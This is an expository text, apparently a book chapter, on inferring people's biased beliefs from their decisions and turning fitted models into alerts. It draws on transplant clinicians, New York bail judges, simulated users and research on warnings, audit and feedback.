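The test works much less well for the fixed bias in the theorem. If someone misses some successes but recognises every failure (v = 0), they react to forced failures exactly as an unbiased person would, so the test cannot detect the bias. With v = 0.1, as in the example above, they would mistake about 1.6 of the 16 failures for successes. They would then expect a success rate of about 30% instead of 23%, a small difference to detect from their choices. Forcing successes would expose this bias better. After 16 forced successes, an unbiased person would expect a success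 rate of 95%, and the biased person would expect about 81%.

The observer also needs to know how firmly the person held their belief before the test. An unbiased person who had seen 190 successes and 10 failures would still expect a success rate of 88% after 16 forced failures. They would probably stay with the option, and the test would classify them as biased.

In transplantation, forcing a failure would mean harming a patient or lying to a clinician about a patient's outcome. The lie could also lead to deaths, because clinicians who learn properly would stop accepting a good kind of liver. Biechy and colleagues write that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited", and that even 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive in real use. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to. For example, a clinician could agree to work through a simulated series of offers,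 although a simulated death may not affect them as a real one would.

Biechy and colleagues imagine the observer as an AI system that adapts to its user. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the task. It did no better than chance when it was given only choices, but its accuracy reached 68% when it was also told which failures were forced.

### When the observer sees outcomes

An observer who sees real outcomes can eventually tell the biased person from the unbiased one, even without interfering. The better option succeeds 90% of the time for the biased person and 73% of the time for the unbiased one. If the person is biased, it takes an average of about 34 outcomes of that option for the evidence to favour the correct explanation by 20 to 1. With the other option, where the rates are 50% and 45%, it takes about 600. In a simulation by Biechy and colleagues, an observer who saw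 outcomes became increasingly sure of the right answer, while one who saw only choices stayed at 50%.

This comparison is easier than a real one because the observer has only two candidates to choose between. More often, outcomes tell the observer that the true rates are 0.9 and 0.5, and the observer has to work out why the person acts as if they were something else. If the observer could also recover the perceived rates of 0.73 and 0.45 from the person's choices, the formula for ν would give two equations:

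0.9u + 0.1v = 0.73

0.5u + 0.5v = 0.45

Their only solution is u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, so the observer would have identified the bias exactly.

Choices mostly reveal the gap between the perceived rates, and only in combination with noise. Under the softmax rule, a person who perceives a gap of 0.28 with a steepness of 10 chooses exactly like one who perceives the true gap of 0.40 with a steepness of 7. The observer could therefore mistake the bias for inconsistency. To tell the two apart, the observer has to look at what happens after individual outcomes. Mistaking a failure for a success also affects a person's later choices, whereas a random slip in one choice leaves their beliefs about the options unchanged.

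### How economists test for mistakes

A bias is harder to identify when outcomes exist for only some decisions and the decision-maker may know things that the record omits. Economists have studied this problem in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, based partly on the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who releases someone who appears high-risk from the record may have underestimated the risk, wanted to be lenient with young people, or learnt something reassuring in the courtroom. The data show whether released defendants returned to court, but not whether detained defendants would have.

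Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out which decisions a judge with accurate beliefs could make. Such a judge releases defendants whose risk is below some threshold and detains those above it. The threshold can be anything, and the judge can have any amount of private information. But among defendants whom the judge has no other reason to treat differently, those released should never be riskier than those detained. The test sorts these defendants into groups by predicted risk and checks whether

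highest failure rate among released defendants, in any group ≤ lowest upper limit on the failure rate of detained defendants, in any group

Suppose 40% of the high-risk defendants a judge releases fail to appear, while at most 27% of the low-risk defendants the judge detains would have failed to appear. The judge could do better by releasing more low-risk defendants and fewer high-risk ones. This is true whatever the threshold is and whatever the judge learnt in court.

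The upper limit comes from comparing judges. New York's courts assign cases to judges almost at random within a given courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 low-risk defendants, and 8 of them fail to appear. Even if all 5 detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the total would be 13. A strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 5 fail to appear. That leaves at most 8 of the 30 detained defendants, or 27%, who would have failed to appear.

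The test needs both ingredients. If every recorded characteristic could affect the judge's preferences, some set of preferences could explain almost any pattern of releases. Without an upper limit on the risk of detained defendants, one could always suppose that the judge somehow knew all of them would fail to appear.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013 (243,118 cases in total). They predicted each defendant's risk with machine learning models trained on defendants whom other judges had released. The table shows the share of judges who failed the test under different assumptions about their preferences. The last column corrects for the fact that some of the 25 would fail by chance.

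| Characteristics that may affect the judge's preferences | Failed, uncorrected | Failed, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The corrected figures correspond to between five and eight judges. The published version of the earlier paper, Rambachan (2024), gives the same minimum of 20%. The judges who passed may also have made mistakes, because the test only detects decisions that no permitted preference or private information could explain.

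Where the data were informative, the judges who failed had underreacted to risk by treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all involved the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk or the fifth with the highest. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at the defendants in between, every judge passed. This resembles the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, in which people treated strong evidence as weaker than it was. But the test compares judgments about different defendants and doesn't follow how a judge's beliefs change, so it can't show whether the judges updated badly or had never learnt how much the risk varies.

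The results also depend on what the analyst assumes judges are trying to prevent. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a failure to appear or a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% of judges failed the test. When they let judges give different weights to failures to appear, violent crimes and other crimes, the figure was again at least 20%. An analyst who gets the judges' goal wrong may therefore find many more mistakes than there are.

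Unrecorded facts can still distort the test's results if they affect preferences as well as risk. Suppose defendants with young children miss court more often, and judges are reluctant to detain them for the children's sake. A judge who knows the risk and releases these defendants anyway could appear to have misjudged it.

Other researchers rely on stronger assumptions. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared the combined decisions of New York's judges with those of a machine learning rule. As Rambachan points out, this comparison requires all the judges to have the same preferences and the same kind of private information. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied which emergency patients doctors send for a stress test, which can help show whether a patient has had a heart attack. Research of this kind assumes that a doctor weighs the costs and benefits the same way for every patient,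 so a patient's characteristics affect the decision only by changing the estimated risk. That seems reasonable for many patients, but a doctor might hesitate to test a frail patient who could not tolerate the treatment.

Random assignment is also useful for purposes other than finding mistaken predictions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used it to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants in New York, including those whom judges detained. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. That figure covers disparate impact from any source, so we can't tell from it alone whether judges had false beliefs or different preferences.

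### Data that narrow the explanations

Consider again the clinician who accepts 70% of livers when colleagues accept 88%. Several kinds of data would help to determine why.

Outcomes can help test whether the clinician is acting on private information. If the clinician sees hidden damage, the livers they decline should do worse than the record predicts when other centres transplant them. This is easier to test in transplantation than in the courts, because another patient often receives a declined liver, whereas nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. The comparison is imperfect, since the other patient may be healthier or sicker than the clinician's own.

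Randomly assigning offers to clinicians makes it fair to compare them. A rota that determines who is on call when an offer arrives could come close to random assignment, unless clinicians swap shifts to avoid difficult cases or a centre sends its most complicated offers to the same few people.

**Stated beliefs** can distinguish a false belief from a different goal, which more decisions could not do in this example, however many there were. Before deciding, the clinician would estimate the patient's chance of surviving a year with the liver and without it. A stated gain of about 4 points would support the false belief explanation, while a gain of 10 points would suggest looking for a different goal or noise. The clinician could also say how many cases the estimate is based on, which would help distinguish an overreaction from a correct response to limited experience.

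People don't always act on the beliefs they state, though. The students in Barron and Yechiam's study overestimated the chance of a rare loss but usually gambled anyway, so an analyst who trusted their answers could conclude that they liked risk when they were actually neglecting the loss. Stated beliefs are therefore most useful when the analyst can check them against choices in which the rare outcome is sometimes good and sometimes bad.

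## Turning a fitted model into a warning

Chan and colleagues open their paper on inverse online learning by suggesting that a model of someone's decisions could help alert that person to "potential biases or oversights". They did not build or test such an alert. They hoped that understanding clinicians' decisions would eventually lead to more tailored support than existing tools give, many of which suggest only the theoretically best action.

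An alert would need five steps:

1. Estimate what the decision-maker currently believes.
2. Compute the benchmark belief from the same evidence.
3. Measure the gap between the two.
4. Set a threshold for how large a gap to flag.
5. Choose the message, and who receives it.

Inverse online learning supplies only part of the first step. Its published estimates of a clinician's memory use later decisions as well as earlier ones, and a live alert would have only the earlier ones. The perceived effect it estimates also has no fixed unit, because larger weights and a larger threshold with a lower steepness can predict the same decisions. The analyst would therefore need other information, such as a few estimates stated by the clinician, to convert the perceived effect into a complication rate.

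### Flagging an overreaction

Suppose the analyst has solved those problems. A clinician has seen 5 complications in 100 transplants of a certain kind, so the benchmark is 5%. The next transplant leads to a complication. The benchmark rises to 6 in 101, or 5.9%, but the fitted belief jumps to 14.5%, as it would under the adjustment rule with a learning rate of 0.1.

The gap is 8.6 percentage points. To justify a belief of 14.5%, the clinician would have needed about eleven complications in a row, not one. A message could state the evidence ("6 complications in your last 101 cases"), the gap ("you seem to be treating this risk as more than twice what your record supports") or a recommendation ("consider accepting this liver"). Stating the evidence is safest if the fitted belief might be wrong, because the evidence is true whatever the clinician believes.

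A gap may also be too unimportant to mention. If this clinician accepts such livers whenever they think the risk is below 30%, they will accept whether they believe it is 5.9% or 14.5%. If their limit is about 10%, the error could turn an acceptance into a refusal.

Some robotics researchers use relevance as the threshold. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) consider a person who comes home after most objects have moved. A robot follows the person, estimates which objects they have seen, and lists those they probably still expect to find in the old place. A language model then picks the ones that matter for the person's next activity, such as cooking. The researchers evaluated this mainly with a simulated person. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot stays silent about a false belief until it blocks what the person is trying to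 do. That works for someone looking for an apple, but a clinician with a false belief would simply decline the liver without being visibly blocked, so the warning has to come before the decision.

### Flagging a forgotten risk and an ignored variable

Now suppose the same clinician's next 30 transplants go well. The benchmark falls to 6 in 131, or 4.6%, and the fitted belief falls to 0.6% under the same rule as before. The clinician now seems to be neglecting the risk they recently exaggerated, so the model should flag underestimation instead of overestimation.

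A threshold in percentage points would miss this, because the gap is only 4 points and a belief can never fall more than 4.6 points below a 4.6% benchmark. A ratio works better for rare events. For example, the rule could flag any belief that is more than double the benchmark or less than half of it. This clinician would then receive a flag before each of the first three decisions after the complication, and again from the seventeenth success onwards. Repeating the alert at every decision would soon become a nuisance, so the rule would also need a limit on repeats.

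A third flag could point out a variable that the clinician seems to ignore, because its fitted weight is close to zero. Suppose outcome data show that each extra hour of transport reduces the one-year survival benefit of accepting a liver by 2 percentage points, while the clinician's fitted weight is only 0.1 points. For a liver with one extra hour of transport, the clinician underestimates the loss by 1.9 points, which hardly matters. With six extra hours, they underestimate it by 11.4 points. It makes sense to flag only the second offer, even though the weight is the same in both.

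| Flag | Fitted | Benchmark | What the message could point out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | 14.5% risk | 5.9% risk | One complication has changed the record very little |
| Forgotten risk | 0.6% risk | 4.6% risk | Complications still occur, despite 30 good results |
| Ignored variable | 0.1 points per hour | 2 points per hour | This liver has travelled unusually far |

The third flag could help people with selective attention, like Schwartzstein's student, but it is easy to get wrong. The right weight for a feature can be zero even if the feature strongly predicts survival. For example, if being older shortens patients' survival by the same amount with or without the liver, their age should not affect whether the clinician accepts it. The fitted weight on transport can also be near zero because the clinician judges transport by the distance to the donor hospital, and the model has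 given the weight to distance.

A low weight may even be deliberate. Chan and colleagues suggest that clinicians deliberately came to rely less on the MELD score, which an automatic check might have flagged as an oversight.

### Uncertainty in the fitted belief

The examples so far treat the fitted belief as known, but the analyst has to infer it from decisions, and one decision is weak evidence. Suppose the clinician follows the S-shaped acceptance curve with a steepness of 20 and is undecided at a perceived risk of 10%. They would decline the next liver 31% of the time if they held the benchmark belief of 5.9%, and 71% of the time if they held a belief of 14.5%. A refusal is therefore 2.3 times as likely if the clinician has overreacted.

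If 10% of clinicians overreact in this way and the others follow the benchmark, one refusal raises the probability that this clinician overreacts from 10% to 20%. The probability passes 90% only after the clinician has refused six livers in a row, which is what the alert was meant to prevent.

A forgotten risk is even harder to detect. A clinician who believes the risk is 0.6% accepts 87% of these livers, and one who believes it is 4.6% accepts 75%. An acceptance is only 1.16 times as likely under the false belief, so the analyst would need about 30 acceptances in a row to be as confident, and both beliefs would change in the meantime. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the analyst knows the steepness and the point of indecision, and has only two beliefs to choose between.

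One way to allow for this uncertainty is to multiply the gap under each explanation by that explanation's probability. After one refusal, a gap of 8.6 points under an explanation with a 20% probability counts as 1.7 points. After six refusals, the explanation is more probable, so the same gap counts as about 8 points.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses a rule of this kind for a computer program that a person teaches to sort cards. The program considers several models of the teacher, including some with biases, and estimates where the teacher is wrong about what the program has learned. It comments on a misunderstanding only when the weighted gap exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose by experiment. It might then tell the teacher that they seem to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

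Unlike many such systems, this one was tested with real people. Among the 30 participants whose data the researchers analysed, teachers chose more informative cards with this program than with simpler versions, though there was little evidence that they taught faster. The misunderstandings were easier to identify than a clinician's would be, because the program had access to exactly what it had learned and what it had told the teacher.

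Even a precisely estimated gap doesn't prove that the person is biased. Biechy and colleagues showed that rival explanations can fit equally well when the only data are the person's choices.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose 10% of people overreact, and a flag catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
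| Overreact | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not overreact | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags (47%) are right, although the flag classifies 89% of people correctly. This is because people who don't overreact are nine times as common as those who do.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the error is. If 30% of people overreacted, 77% of flags would be correct, and if 2% did, only 14% would be. A stricter threshold can raise this share. If it caught 60% of those who overreact and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, 69% of flags would be correct, but it would miss 40 people who overreact instead of 20.

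Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If each check has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging someone, 65% of people who don't overreact will receive at least one false flag in ten checks. Requiring two flags in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate per pair of checks to 1% and the share of overreactions caught to 64%, so 88% of the remaining flags would be right. These figures all assume that errors are independent, but if the model mistakes a clinician's private information for a bias, it will probably make the same mistake at the next check.

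A system can also learn from data when to speak, if the person states an estimate first. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. An algorithm also estimated this risk for each defendant. Using 6,250 predictions with known outcomes from an earlier experiment, the researchers trained a rule to show the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's.

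In the new experiment, which had 1,096 participants in five groups, the rule was right about whether to give advice 74.1% of the time. Always showing the estimate would have been right 42.0% of the time. The rule gave advice on 37.0% of predictions, and the algorithm was more accurate than the person on 37.5%. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the advice was warranted.

People who received this selective advice made final predictions that were off by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate. They wrongly rated fewer of the harmless defendants as high-risk (23% compared with 38%), but more of those who went on to violate their terms as low-risk (51% compared with 42%). Whoever sets the threshold for an alert has to decide which of these errors is worse.

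Asking decision-makers for their estimate first removes most of the difficulty of inferring their beliefs from their choices. However, it takes up their time, and someone who neglects a rare event when choosing may still state its probability correctly, so the alert would not go off.

### Who chooses the benchmark

The benchmark in the worked example treats the clinician's own 100 cases as the relevant evidence. A hospital could reasonably choose something else:

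| Evidence behind the original 5% | Benchmark after one more complication | Fitted belief of 14.5% as a multiple of it | Flag if more than double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's last 20 cases (1 complication) | 9.5% | 1.5 | No |
| Clinician's last 100 cases (5 complications) | 5.9% | 2.4 | Yes |
| 1,000 cases from many centres (50 complications) | 5.1% | 2.8 | Yes |

The short record is a better guide if the surgical technique has just changed, and the long one is better if nothing has changed. The model could therefore flag a clinician as biased for correctly taking a recent change into account. A hospital that wants more transplants could also choose the evidence that makes caution look like a bias.

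Wall, Blaha and colleagues describe in *Warning, Bias May Occur* how a badly chosen benchmark produces false flags. They propose measuring bias in data analysts from the items they click on. Their simplest benchmark assumes an unbiased analyst is equally likely to click on any item. If a supervisor has told an analyst to investigate only the female suspects, the measure will report a gender bias. The benchmark has to reflect the analyst's task, which the software may not know.

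Some of their measures also combine the size of an imbalance in clicks with the strength of the evidence for it. The score rises towards 1 as the pattern of clicks becomes less likely to have arisen by chance, so with enough clicks, even a slight imbalance will score close to 1. A good threshold would require the imbalance to be both well established and large enough to matter.

Another option is to use what most people do as the benchmark. *Personalized Detection of Cognitive Biases in Actions of Users from Their Logs* (Sinha, Asija and colleagues, 2022) did this with marketing analysts who repeatedly used the same software to divide customers into groups. A neural network predicted each analyst's actions from their previous six visits, and its weights indicated how much each visit counted. The researchers labelled an analyst as having anchoring bias if early visits counted for more than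 in a pattern common to all users, and recency bias if late visits did.

The researchers classified 244 analysts, labelling 79% as anchoring, 12% as recency and 9% as inconclusive. No independent evidence showed which labels were right. An analyst who sticks to an early routine may simply have found one that works. When the researchers showed the patterns to nine experienced analysts, eight recognised the recency pattern, but only four associated the other pattern with anchoring. The labels also depended on the number of visits in the comparison. In a smaller set of 97 analysts, using eight visits instead of six changed the label for 21%.

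When a benchmark labels 91% of people as biased, the result may reflect the benchmark more than the people. This benchmark was based largely on about 800 users whom the researchers had excluded from classification, mainly because they had made too few visits. A crowd benchmark also can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. If nearly all clinicians wrongly distrust livers from donors who took longer to die, the benchmark will flag the clinician who accepts them.

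The choice of benchmark matters more when someone other than the decision-maker sees the flag. A clinician can dismiss a wrong flag sent only to them, but a supervisor may not know the flag is wrong. Wall and colleagues consider sending flags to the user, to the software so that it can adapt, or to a third party such as a colleague or supervisor. Chan and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could be misused to unfairly attribute incorrect intentions to someone.

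### Tracking a simulated user's memory

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) comes closest to connecting all five steps in real time, though only with simulated users. A program estimates how forgetful a user is and what the user currently believes, and an assistant uses those estimates to decide whether to help.

The users act sensibly on what they remember, but their memory decays. Each user starts in the corridor of a small T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user has to reach the arm at the top that contains the same object. Users see only the squares immediately around them, so they have to look in the room, remember the object and then turn the right way. They get a larger reward for reaching the correct arm sooner.

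At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from memory. The user then works out a new belief from whatever is left. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 11 values of θ from 0 to 1, and the resulting behaviour looks plausible:

- With θ = 0, the user looks at the object once and goes straight to the correct arm.
- With θ = 0.4, the user spends longer looking, to store more sightings.
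- With θ = 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- With θ = 1, the user skips the room and guesses.

The program has to infer both θ and the contents of the user's memory from the user's movements. Considering every possible history of forgetting would quickly become unmanageable, so it uses a *nested particle filter*. A particle is a guess with a weight that reflects how well it has explained the user's behaviour so far. The outer particles are guesses about θ. Each has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses about what a user with that θ now remembers. After each move, the program does the following:

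1. It updates every guessed memory by adding what the user has just seen and deleting sightings at random at the rate θ.
2. It works out what a user with each of those memories would believe.
3. It calculates how likely that user would be to make the observed move.
4. It raises the weight of guesses that made the move likely and lowers the weight of the others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7, and that the user has seen the ball and then turns back towards the room. If θ is 0, the user has perfect memory and would turn back 2% of the time. If θ is 0.7, the user has a 70% chance of having already forgotten the ball. They would turn back 80% of the time if they had forgotten it and 5% of the time if they remembered, or 57.5% of the time overall. This one move therefore raises the probability that θ, a lasting trait of the user, is 0.7 from 50% to 97%.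 It also changes the estimate of the user's current belief, because if θ is 0.7, the probability that they have forgotten the ball rises from 70% to 97%.

The average error in the estimate of θ had fallen 90% by step 45 and 95% by step 78, and it reached 0.0087 by step 100. However, different values of θ can lead to similar behaviour. In one run where the true value was 0.4, both 0.4 and 0.6 were plausible for a time before the estimate settled on 0.4.

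This accuracy depends on favourable conditions. The true θ was always one of the 11 values the program considered. The program also knew the layout of the maze, saw everything the user saw, and used the same model of forgetting that had generated the user's behaviour. A real person's memory would not follow that model exactly. The reported errors also concern only the estimates of θ, whereas an alert would require accurate estimates of the user's momentary beliefs.

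### Choosing between a reminder and advice

The assistant tracks the user's moves and has the goal's location. At each step, it can do nothing, remind the user of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It learned by trial and error to balance these penalties against the reward for reaching the goal.

It rarely intervened with users whose θ was 0.3 or lower. It gave more reminders and more direct advice to those between 0.4 and 0.8. For the most forgetful users, whose θ was 0.9 or above, it relied more on direct advice, because they would forget a reminder almost immediately. In the runs that Zhu and colleagues plotted, it usually helped near the end of the maze, just before the user had to choose an arm.

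The researchers also had to specify how users respond to help. In their model, users always believe a reminder, but follow a recommended move only if they are uncertain enough about what to do. These assumptions seem reasonable, but they mean the results can't show whether real people would trust either kind of message. Zhu and colleagues report which help the assistant gave and when, but not how much more often users reached the goal because of it.

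An assistant could remind the clinician who has forgotten a risk of the number of past complications, or directly advise them to decline the liver or take a precaution. The reminder requires only an accurate record, but to give direct advice the assistant must know the right decision. It knew this in the maze, but nobody knows it for certain when an organ is offered.

The clinician who overreacts to the latest complication is harder to fit into this framework. The simulated users forget evidence but reason correctly from what they remember, so reminding them of the missing sighting fully corrects their belief. The clinician, however, may remember the other 100 cases and still give them too little weight.

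## Whether warnings change decisions

An alert from a fitted model would point out something in people's own records that they had failed to use. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) reports a field experiment with Indonesian seaweed farmers that comes close to testing whether this helps. The farmers had grown seaweed for 18 years on average and had still overlooked something that affected their income.

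### A summary of the farmers' own results

The farmers cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. In a survey of 489 farmers, 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not even guess the best size, but nearly all could state the distance between their lines. Schwartzstein's theory of selective attention predicts this pattern for people who doubt that pod size matters.

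The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, they sorted the pods that the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and compared the yields. They estimated that using only the best of these sizes would have raised the typical farmer's income by 7% compared with the average size and 23% compared with the worst. These farmers could therefore have learned from the different sizes they already planted every season, but they had not noticed the differences in yield. For the other 52, the researchers tested a wider range of sizes, and the estimated gain over the farmer's average size was 38%.

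The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they had access to all the raw data. Yet when the researchers returned after the trials, they found no detectable change in practice compared with a control group. They then gave each farmer a table of results from that farmer's plot and talked through it, pointing out the best size. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by 16 percentage points relative to the control group.

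Farmers might exaggerate such changes to please a visitor, so the researchers also measured the pods. The pods had grown by 7 grams more than the control group's, on an average of roughly 100 grams, which is borderline significant. The change between the last two visits is more convincing. After the farmers saw the summary, their pods grew by about 7 grams while the control group's shrank by about 2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The average combines farmers who learnt that they should use larger pods with farmers who learnt the opposite, so it may understate how much individuals changed their pod sizes.

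The trials also tested the distance between pods for some farmers. Most already used a distance close to the better of the two tested, and the summary did not change what they did.

The table came with a conversation that named the best size, so we can't tell whether the evidence or the advice persuaded people. The evidence may have mattered more, because at the start about 40% of farmers said they would change their methods in response to results from other plots, while only about 10% said they would on the recommendation of a government or charity. The researchers did not measure whether later harvests improved.

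### When a summary makes people bolder

Summaries can have the opposite effect when people overlook a rare event. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) had 89 students press one button per round for 200 rounds, on a screen with two areas of 130 buttons each. A button in the safe area almost always cost 2 pennies, while one in the risky area usually cost 1 penny but had a 1-in-200 chance of costing 200. The average cost was about the same in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout.

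Some students saw only what their own button cost. Others also saw a summary, every second round, of how many buttons in each area had produced each result. The students who saw summaries had a 34% higher share of risky choices. Students in the main experiment could move only to neighbouring buttons, but the effect also appeared in a smaller version without that restriction, where people chose the risky area 52% of the time without summaries and 77% with them.

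The summaries included any rare losses that occurred. With 130 buttons, 48% of summaries would include at least one loss of 200. But a summary with one such loss still showed that the other 129 risky buttons had done better than the usual safe one. Yechiam and colleagues conclude that people respond mainly to how often an option does better, and too little to how badly it sometimes does. Students took slightly less risk after a summary that included the large loss, and the number of such losses made no difference. In a second task, where the risky area did worse about half the time, the summaries had no clear effect.

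Two follow-up experiments found smaller increases. In one, people started far from the risky area and saw summaries only for that area, and their share of risky choices was 22% higher than without summaries. In the other, the risky area cost about 25% more on average than the safe one, and the increase was 16%. Each experiment alone gives borderline evidence, but together they show an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

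This is a problem for reminders to clinicians who seem to have forgotten a risk. A clinician who reads "6 complications in your last 131 cases" also learns that 125 cases went well. The reminder could instead compare the average results of accepting and declining, as the farmers' tables compared the returns from different sizes. That might work better, but these experiments did not test such a message.

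### Warnings that come after safe experience

A fitted model needs a record of decisions, so its alerts can only reach people who already have experience. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested whether a warning works less well for such people. Participants chose 100 times between 10 cents for certain and a gamble that paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. One group read about the possible loss before starting. The other read about it after 50 rounds and learnt that it had been possible from the start.

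By the last 50 rounds, both groups had read the same warning. In a version where everyone also saw the outcomes of both options, the two groups had the same evidence in a different order, which should make no difference to a Bayesian. Yet the group warned early gambled 53% of the time, and the group warned late gambled 80% of the time. These figures exclude the few people who saw the loss happen. To avoid excluding anyone, the researchers ran another version in which participants would learn of any loss only at the end. The results were similar, at 46% and 71%.

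Barron and colleagues estimate that 10% to 30% of the difference comes from habit, since people who had been gambling for 50 rounds tended to carry on. They attribute the rest to a *primacy effect*, in which a warning carries more weight if people receive it before they have any experience.

But a warning seems to have a lasting effect only if people start making decisions soon after receiving it. In a further experiment, participants spent the first 50 rounds watching outcomes instead of choosing. The early warning then had no clear advantage, and people who had received it gambled 77% of the time.

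The gamble was worth slightly more on average (11.5 cents), so the late group were not necessarily making a mistake. But when another 50 people read a full description of both options and committed in advance to 100 rounds, only about a quarter of their choices were for the gamble. The early warning brought people closer to what they would apparently choose with full information.

Similar differences appear outside the laboratory. Barron and colleagues cite the stomach drug cisapride, which received a prominent safety warning in the United States in 1995. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Miron-Shatz, Barron and colleagues (2010), in *To give or not to give*, surveyed 218 American parents who had heard an official warning against giving cough and cold medicines to children under two. Of those with no older children, 53% intended to stop, compared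 with 28% of those with older children.

Experienced users may have good reasons to respond differently to a warning, such as knowing that they tolerate a drug. In the survey, 40% of the experienced parents who had heard a lot about the warning intended to stop, compared with 15% of the rest. Repetition may help, or parents who took the warning seriously may have paid more attention to the news.

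### Feedback to clinicians

Health services already use something like an alert about someone's own record. In *audit and feedback*, they measure what clinicians have done over a period, compare it with a standard and show them the result. The 2026 version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. In the 177 trials that could be pooled, feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4.1 to 8.2. But the median improvement was 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no improvement.

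Feedback had larger effects when it covered the individual instead of the team, came with a plan for improvement and involved a colleague the recipient knew. Comparing people with top performers or a benchmark also helped, but comparing them with the average of their peers made no clear difference. Repeated feedback had smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected. These patterns come from comparing trials that may have differed in other ways, and more than half of the groups in the trials also received education.

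These trials mostly concerned prescribing and ordering tests, where clinicians can follow a recommendation without changing any belief about risk. They can also apply it too broadly. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* concludes that feedback probably reduces the number of scans slightly, but finds no clear evidence that the remaining scans are more appropriate, so doctors may be cutting useful scans along with useless ones. An alert to a doctor who overtests after a memorable diagnosis could have the same effect, so a trial should check which tests the doctor stops ordering as well as how many.

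A French trial is closer to learning from outcomes. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) reports that a random selection of the 40 surgical departments in the trial received control charts every quarter. A control chart plots results over time and shows how much they would vary by chance, so it could discourage a team from overreacting to one bad case. In the departments with charts, the risk of a major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points compared with the others. However, those departments also trained local champions, held team meetings and wrote improvement plans, so the trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the charts.

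### When clinicians override an alert

Ivers and Foy distinguish feedback, which summarises past practice, from clinical decision support, which prompts a decision about a specific patient. An alert before an organ offer would be decision support, and the clinician would have to follow or override it immediately.

The evidence for such prompts is less certain than the evidence for feedback. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled four trials that combined decision support with education to reduce low-value care. The odds of such care fell by 23%, but the margin of error ran from a 66% fall to a 77% rise. In six trials of feedback, the odds fell by 18%, with a margin of error from a 33% fall to no change.

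Overriding a false alarm is the right response, so a high override rate does not prove that an alert has failed. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 90 of the 170 flags were wrong, so clinicians with perfect judgement would override 53% of the flags. Clinicians who overrode half of the flags at random would have almost the same override rate, but would ignore about 40 correct warnings. Judging an alert therefore requires knowing which flags people override and what happens to those patients.

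People may also learn from experience to ignore alerts. If only 14% of flags are right, as in the example where 2% of people overreact, correct flags are rare. A clinician who thinks back to five past flags has a 47% chance of recalling only wrong ones. The clinician could then dismiss the alert because of the same neglect of rare events that it was meant to correct.

Advice from a colleague may change decisions more often. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* describes an Iranian programme in which pharmacists reviewed antibiotic prescriptions and doctors accepted 80.2% of their recommended changes. But the pharmacists were advising on prescriptions, which they knew well, rather than telling doctors that they had drawn the wrong lesson from a past case.

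### Correcting a sequence without a warning

A system can also act on a fitted model without warning anyone. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, studied anchoring in university admissions, where a reviewer's judgement of one applicant can depend on the applicants seen earlier. Their method predicts which decisions anchoring has influenced and changes how the cases reach the reviewer, who doesn't need to know about the bias. In a test with online participants, it reduced the bias and raised agreement with the correct answers by 7%.

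Interviewers show a pattern that resembles the asylum judges' tendency to alternate. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024) found that the previous candidate had an especially strong influence on interviewers' votes. In hiring, a candidate was about 40% less likely to receive a "yes" vote if the previous candidate had received one. Radbruch and Schiprowski consider changing the interview process as a remedy, which would avoid having to convince each interviewer that they are biased.

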